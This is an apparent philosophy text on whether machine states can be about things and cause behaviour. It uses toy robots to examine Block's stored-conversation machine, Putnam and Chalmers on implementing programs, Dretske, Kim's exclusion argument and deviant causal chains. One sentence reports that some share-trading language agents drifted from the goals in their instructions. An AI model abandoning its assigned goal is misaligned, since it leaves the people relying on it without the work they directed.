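Evidence about people could test the view that aboutness needs experience. A word shown on a screen too briefly to notice can still make a related word easier to recognise. If such unnoticed states guide a wide range of behaviour according to what the word means, it will be harder to maintain that only experience makes a state about something. Searle's view would become testable if somebody identified the causal power it appeals to and showed that people who lose that power stop understanding, even though their brain activity keeps the same organisation. This would be hard to show, because those people would presumably give the same answers as before, even when asked whether they still understood.

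## Does what a state means make any difference to what happens?

Even if the gate register really is about the gate, and this meaning is the robot's own, the meaning could still have no effect on what the robot does. The wheels turn because a voltage reaches the motor, and the same voltage would apparently turn them the same way whatever the register meant. But an intention is supposed to make things happen. If nothing the robot does depends on what its states mean, then "it went right in order to get a charge" is at best a loose description of its wiring.

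### States defined by what they do

Functionalism tries to avoid this problem by defining mental states by their causal roles. It replaced behaviourism, which tried to define them as dispositions to behave. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* retells an objection to behaviourism by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Suppose that wanting an ice cream cone is a disposition to grasp one when somebody offers it. People who want a cone won't grasp it if they think it is a tube of axle grease, or if they want more to avoid owing a favour. What a desire leads to depends on the person's other mental states, so a single desire can't be defined by behaviour alone.

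Functionalists therefore define mental states by their relations to one another as well as to behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes two versions. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam identified a creature's mental states with the states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a table of instructions. In the simplest form of this theory, according to Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*, each mental state is a *total* state of the machine. This fits people badly, because a machine is in only one total state at a time, while a person can want coffee and simultaneously believe that it is raining.

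David Lewis's version, from 1972, allows many states at once. It starts from commonplaces of everyday psychology, for example that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. We then replace each mental word with a variable. The result, a *Ramsey sentence*, is the claim that there are some states with these causal relations to one another, to what happens to the creature and to what it does. Whatever states make the sentence true are the creature's beliefs and desires. A very short Ramsey sentence for the chooser robot in cell 6 would be that there are states *x* and *y* such that:

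- an open gate causes *x*, and a closed gate removes it;
- *y* lasts whether the gate is open or closed;
- *x* and *y* together cause a move to the right;
- *y* without *x* causes a move to the left.

The robot's *x* is a 1 in the gate register, and its *y* is the ranking that puts the charger first. The sentence doesn't mention silicon, so a robot made of brass gears could also make it true, which is why functionalism seems favorable to machine minds. Block gives a similar reason for not requiring a mind to work like a human one inside. Suppose we met Martians who behaved just like us, and psychologists then found that their minds processed information differently. It would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent.

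But the sentence is too short, because the table robot with 44 lines also satisfies it, with its gate sensor as *x* and its switch as *y*. A longer sentence could exclude that robot by describing what happens between the sensor and the wheels, but the longer the sentence gets, the less likely the chooser robot is to satisfy it.

### How much of a desire is a ranking?

A person who wants coffee notices cafés, is disappointed to find one closed, thinks of other places to try, and may decide that sleep matters more. The chooser robot's ranking orders three results and so determines a move. It doesn't direct the robot's attention, prompt it to look for new means, or produce other wants. One might conclude that a ranking on its own does too little of what a desire does to count as a desire.

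Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini review what the main theories of belief and desire imply for *language agents*, programs that store observations, goals and plans as sentences and use a language model to act on them. In their main example, a character in a simulated town called Smallville started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent believes something if its memory contains the corresponding sentence, and desires it if its memory contains that sentence preceded by "You desire that".

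The table gives their conclusions about language agents and applies the same theories to the chooser robot.

| Theory | What wanting something requires | Language agent | Chooser robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as a rational pursuit of it | Yes | Yes, within the corridor |
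| Representationalism | An inner representation of it with the right causal powers | Yes | Yes, if its map and values represent anything |
| Lewis's functionalism | A state that fits the commonplaces of everyday psychology | Yes | It fits only a few of them |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state that fits a scientific theory of human cognition | Perhaps not | No |
| Hedonic theory | Being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so | Only if it is conscious | Only if it is conscious |

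The case for intentionality in language agents depends on whether the stored sentences control what the agent does. They apparently did in Smallville, but some of Arike and colleagues' share-trading agents drifted from the goal in their instructions. Storing a sentence that begins "You desire that" is therefore not enough to give an agent a desire, even on a theory that allows machines to have desires.

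Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something involves dispositions to behave, to think and to have certain experiences, and that a creature with only some of these is a borderline case. We could similarly call the chooser robot's ranking a borderline desire, because it combines with information about the means to select an action, which is a central job of desire. There is a weaker case for calling the feedback robot's target a borderline desire, because it never combines with information about where different moves would lead, and there is no case for the clock robot's count. So this objection rules out desires in those two robots, and it is a reason not to say that the chooser robot *wants* a charge in the full sense. It is a weaker reason to deny that the chooser robot went right for the sake of a charge.

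### A machine made of stored conversations

Block's best-known example is a machine that produces the right behaviour by the wrong internal process. A very large team of programmers lists every series of sentences that somebody could type in an hour, and keeps those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine a definite person giving them, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. It repeats this search after each new remark. In another version, the programmers store only one reply to each possible remark at each point, so the conversations form a tree and the machine is deterministic.

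Either machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. In Block's view, it would still have "the intelligence of a toaster". He used the example to argue against the theory that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. The machine has that capacity, so the theory would have to count it as intelligent.

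Block holds that if engineers built general ways of learning and solving problems into a machine, its intelligence would be its own, so his reasoning does not attribute the intelligence of every designed machine to its designers. But when the conversation machine prints a clever pun, one of the programmers has already thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation. Block compares this with a player who faces two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player's brilliant moves are not evidence of the player's own intelligence.

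Block admits he cannot say exactly what the machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of processing, and suggests it may have something to do with applying general principles. He thinks his argument doesn't need more than this, just as we don't need to know what life is to reject a definition that implies paper clips are alive. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, replies that the machine's problem lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. That may be right about conversation, where it is hard to be sure that a list covers everything, but it is harder to apply to the corridor, where the table robot's 44 lines cover every situation.

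The example counts against theories that look only at behaviour, including interpretationism and the purely behavioural forms of dispositionalism. It also rules out the robot with the 44-line table as a chooser, because someone or something else compared the outcomes before the robot moved. It doesn't rule out functionalism, since a functionalist can require the right inner states. It also doesn't rule out the language model whose rhymes researchers changed by altering a planned word, because that model, unlike a stored list of replies, had a plan that could be altered.

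### The program in the wall

If a thing's inner organisation matters, there has to be a fact about what that organisation is. Putnam, who had by then turned against functionalism, argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object goes through the steps of every *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him could count as running WordStar, an early word processor. If this is correct and anything that runs the right program has a mind, then walls have minds.

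*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's argument step by step. We can apply it to a wall and a traffic light that turns from green to amber to red and back to green. Putnam assumes that the wall is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside constantly affect it. Let *s*₁ stand for all the states the wall is in during the minute after 12:00, *s*₂ for those of the next minute, and so on.

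| Minute starting | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the wall | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ | *s*₇ |
| State of the light | Green | Amber | Red | Green | Amber | Red | Green |

We define "wall-green" as being in *s*₁, *s*₄ or *s*₇, "wall-amber" as being in *s*₂ or *s*₅, and "wall-red" as being in *s*₃ or *s*₆. For seven minutes, the wall goes from wall-green to wall-amber to wall-red and back, just as the light does. The argument uses no special feature of the wall, so it seems to work for any object and any such automaton.

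Chalmers replies that running a program depends on what *would* happen as well as on what does. When the traffic light is amber, it will turn red, however it became amber. But if a lorry had shaken the wall at 12:02, the wall might have gone into a state that has no label. Many programs also have states that a particular run never reaches, and Putnam's labels don't include these.

Chalmers then partly repairs the argument. An object meets the stricter conditions for every automaton without input if it contains a *clock*, a part that reliably runs through a series of states, and a *dial*, a part that stays wherever somebody sets it. Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. Their states follow a single sequence, which nothing that happens in the world can change.

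The chooser robot has input, and its next move depends on which of the 44 combinations of cell, gate and ranking it is in. An ordinary trip from cell 4 to the charger uses seven of them, and we could label seven states of a wall to match. The other 37 concern what the robot would have done in other situations. To include a closed gate, we would have to count some event, such as a knock on the wall, as closing it. The wall state labelled "cell 6" would then have to lead to the "cell 7" state without a knock and to the "cell 5" state with one. A wall's states don't depend on knocks in this way, and relabelling them afterwards doesn't change that.

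Even this condition is too weak, as Chalmers shows with a device that prints 0 whatever number it receives. If we add a dial and a record of all its inputs, the device meets the condition for running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. Chalmers therefore requires the parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object, each of which can vary independently. He calls a program described in this way a *combinatorial state automaton*.

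To run the robot's program, the wall would need one region with eleven states for the cell, a second with two states for the gate and a third with two states for the ranking. All 44 combinations of these states would have to lead to the right next cell. With the gate open, changing only the third region would have to change the first region's next state, whichever cell the first represented. If the first region went to one of its eleven states at random each time, the chance that a given set of labels would fit all 44 cases would be one in 11⁴⁴, or about one in 7 × 10⁴⁵.

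One can still cheat by using an object in which every part records the previous state of all the parts. With three parts, the object triples in size at every step. It would be 729 times larger after the robot's six-tick trip and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 ticks. Chalmers thinks that even these impossibly large objects should not count as running the program. He suggests that the same kind of mechanism should underlie every transition, but leaves the details open.

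Mark Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) defends a weaker result, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same series of states as one particular run of a program. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin about whether blocking a connection to an inactive part of a brain could change what the person is experiencing, even though the block changes nothing that actually happens. This is a serious difficulty for the view that running a program produces experience. It is less serious here, because "the robot went right because right led to a charge" is partly a claim about what the robot would have done if right had led somewhere else.

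Chalmers's conditions rule out walls, rocks and films of robots. They also rule out the clock robot, which passes through the same seven cells as the chooser robot but would try the same moves even if the gate were closed. They don't rule out the 44-line table robot, because its cell reading, gate sensor and switch are separate parts and all 44 combinations lead to the right move. We can rule it out only by including the predictions in the description. Each of the three moves can have the charger, the oil or nothing as its predicted result, and there are two rankings, so there are 3³ × 2 = 54 cases. The chooser robot's stored answers allow all of these cases, but the table robot has no such answers.

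### Songs that break glass

So there can be a fact about which program a machine runs, but whether the *meaning* of its states has any effect is a further question. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske's example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words may be a plea, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant nothing. Perhaps a 1 in the gate register likewise affects the wheels by its voltage alone.

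Dretske answers by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* is the event that sets something off, and a *structuring cause* is what makes the trigger have that effect. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske 2004) gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Dretske argues that biological events trigger our behaviour, but facts about what our inner states represent can be structuring causes of it.

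The learning robot fits this account well. A change in its register to 1 triggers a step to the right only because the register tracked the gate during training. A register that tracked the weather would not have come to control the wheels. By contrast, a song's meaning has nothing to do with why glass breaks at a certain pitch.

What the chooser robot's register indicates made a difference only through the engineer's thoughts, so anyone who thinks the robot's meaning is borrowed can say that the meaning's influence is borrowed too. Dretske's distinction excludes the corridor robot's unused log altogether, because the log's meaning cannot explain anything the robot does.

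Critics complain that Dretske explains why a 1 *generally* produces a step to the right, but doesn't show whether its meaning matters to this particular step. The complaint seems fair, because a Swampman-like copy of the learning robot would take the same step without any history. But when people ask why somebody did something, they often want to know why that sort of situation makes the person act that way, and Dretske answers that question well.

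### Does the physical state leave anything for the ranking to do?

Jaegwon Kim's argument threatens the ranking itself as well as its meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes this problem as the leading objection to the view that mental causes are distinct from physical ones. For the robot, the argument runs:

1. The ranking cannot change unless the robot's physical state changes, but the two are not the same thing, since brass gears could have the same ranking.
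2. The robot's physical state is enough to make its wheels turn right.
3. If one property is enough to produce an effect, no distinct property that depends on it in this way causes that effect.
4. So the ranking does not cause the wheels to turn right.

Line 3 is the *exclusion principle*. The argument applies equally to people if we replace the ranking with a wish and the circuits with a brain state.

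List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reject line 3 because being enough for an effect is not the same as causing it. They use Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and only at red things. Somebody shows it a crimson target and it pecks. The target's being crimson was enough for the peck, but it pecked because the target was red, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. On their account, F makes the difference to G if both of these are true:

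- in all relevantly similar situations where F is present, G is present;
- in all relevantly similar situations where F is absent, G is absent.

We can apply the test to the chooser robot in cell 4, with the gate open and the oil worth 6. Suppose a memory chip stores the result of the comparison as a voltage, and anything above 2.5 volts counts as "charger first".

| Possible cause of the step right | Does it always step right when this is present? | Does it always do something else when this is absent? |
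|---|---|---|
| The charger ranks above the oil | Yes | Yes |
| The charger is worth exactly 10 | Yes | No, since 9 would do |
| The chip is at exactly 4.93 volts | Yes | No, since 4.91 would do |
| The charger is worth more than 0 | No, since at 3 it goes left | Yes |

Only the ranking passes both parts of the test. The exact voltage is too specific, and the charger's having some value is too general. List and Menzies call cases like this *downwards exclusion*, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

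Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time. Many different firing patterns have the same average. If the exact pattern had been different but the intention the same, the monkey would still have reached for the same target, so List and Menzies conclude that the intention made the difference to which target the monkey reached for.

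These results depend on which situations count as similar. List and Menzies assume that, if the exact physical state had been absent, a slightly different one with the same higher-level property could have taken its place. This assumption can fail, so the answer varies from system to system. If a pigeon has learned to peck only at crimson, for example, then crimson rather than red makes the difference to whether it pecks. The assumption usually holds for digital hardware, which ignores small differences in voltage. It is less plausible for the Thinking Machines experiment, where rounding decided how the model named Feynman's birthplace, and nothing the model represented about Feynman seems to have made the difference.

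Kim would reply that a cause must *produce* its effect, not just make a difference to it. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. If it just means being enough for an effect under many conditions, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill causes him not to become pregnant. Jäger's *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* raises two objections to their account and develops an alternative, which casts doubt on their claim that the exclusion principle is false for difference-making. But someone judging a machine mainly needs to know what its behaviour depends on, and difference-making captures this well. The ranking can make a difference to what the machine does without pushing the wheels in addition to the voltage.

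List applies the test to AI systems by asking whether low-level details of the algorithm always explain their actions better, or whether what the system represents and aims at sometimes does. An engineer can change all the chooser robot's moves in the open corridor by swapping two values, which is good evidence for the second answer. The 44-line table robot has no ranking of outcomes that could make such a difference, although its switch does make one.

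The test doesn't fully answer the worry about the soprano, because it shows that the ranking affects what happens, but not that what the ranking is about has any effect. If the same circuit stood for buckets of paint, it would turn the same wheels. To explain why a circuit that stands for a charge controls these wheels, we still need something like Dretske's account of how the robot came to be built or trained.

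### The right movement, caused in the wrong way

A state with the right meaning can also cause the right movement without the movement being intentional. Donald Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake and he lets go. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

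The same thing could happen to the chooser robot. Suppose a large gap between its first and second choices overloads a faulty relay, which jerks the wheels to the right before any command reaches them. The robot ranked "right" first, and this caused it to move right, but it did not move right in order to get a charge.

A common solution requires the movement to be *sensitive* to the content of the state that causes it. If the oil had been worth 20, the gap would again have overloaded the relay and jerked the wheels right, even though "left" ranked first. A working robot would have turned left. The climber's trembling fails in a similar way, because it doesn't depend on the details of what he wanted to do with his hands.

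Sensitivity doesn't deal with every case. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* discusses an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from their brain and stimulates the nerves that produce the matching movement. The movement is sensitive to the patient's intention, but Peacocke thinks it is not the patient's own intentional action. He proposes that the causal chain must not run through another person's intentions. But an assistant might hold together two wires that connect the patient's nerves. The chain would then run through the assistant's intention to hold the wires, yet the patient still seems to move intentionally.

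The philosopher John Bishop tried to use feedback to distinguish the two cases. He required that any feedback about the movement return to the agent's own central processes. With the assistant, it reaches the patient, but in Peacocke's case it reaches only the neurophysiologist. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that the neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to the patient, and it is hard to see why this should make the movement the patient's own. The patient might also get misleading feedback from mirrors and false images, and make the intended movement only by accident.

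When a person is part of the link between a robot's ranking and its wheels, it may help to ask what that person can change. Someone holding two wires together can stop the chooser robot but can't send it left when "right" ranks first. A technician who reads the winning move on a screen and steers the wheels by remote control can send it either way, so its movement depends on the technician's choice as well as on its own ranking. This test is incomplete, because a technician who had faithfully copied the robot's choices for years would be hard to distinguish from a wire.

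The robot with the faulty relay therefore fails, at least for that one movement, and the remote-controlled robot is a doubtful case. The ordinary chooser robot passes, because its wheels follow whichever move ranks first and it uses its new cell number in the next comparison. But the feedback robot also passes, because its movement depends on its stored target, even though it never compares outcomes.
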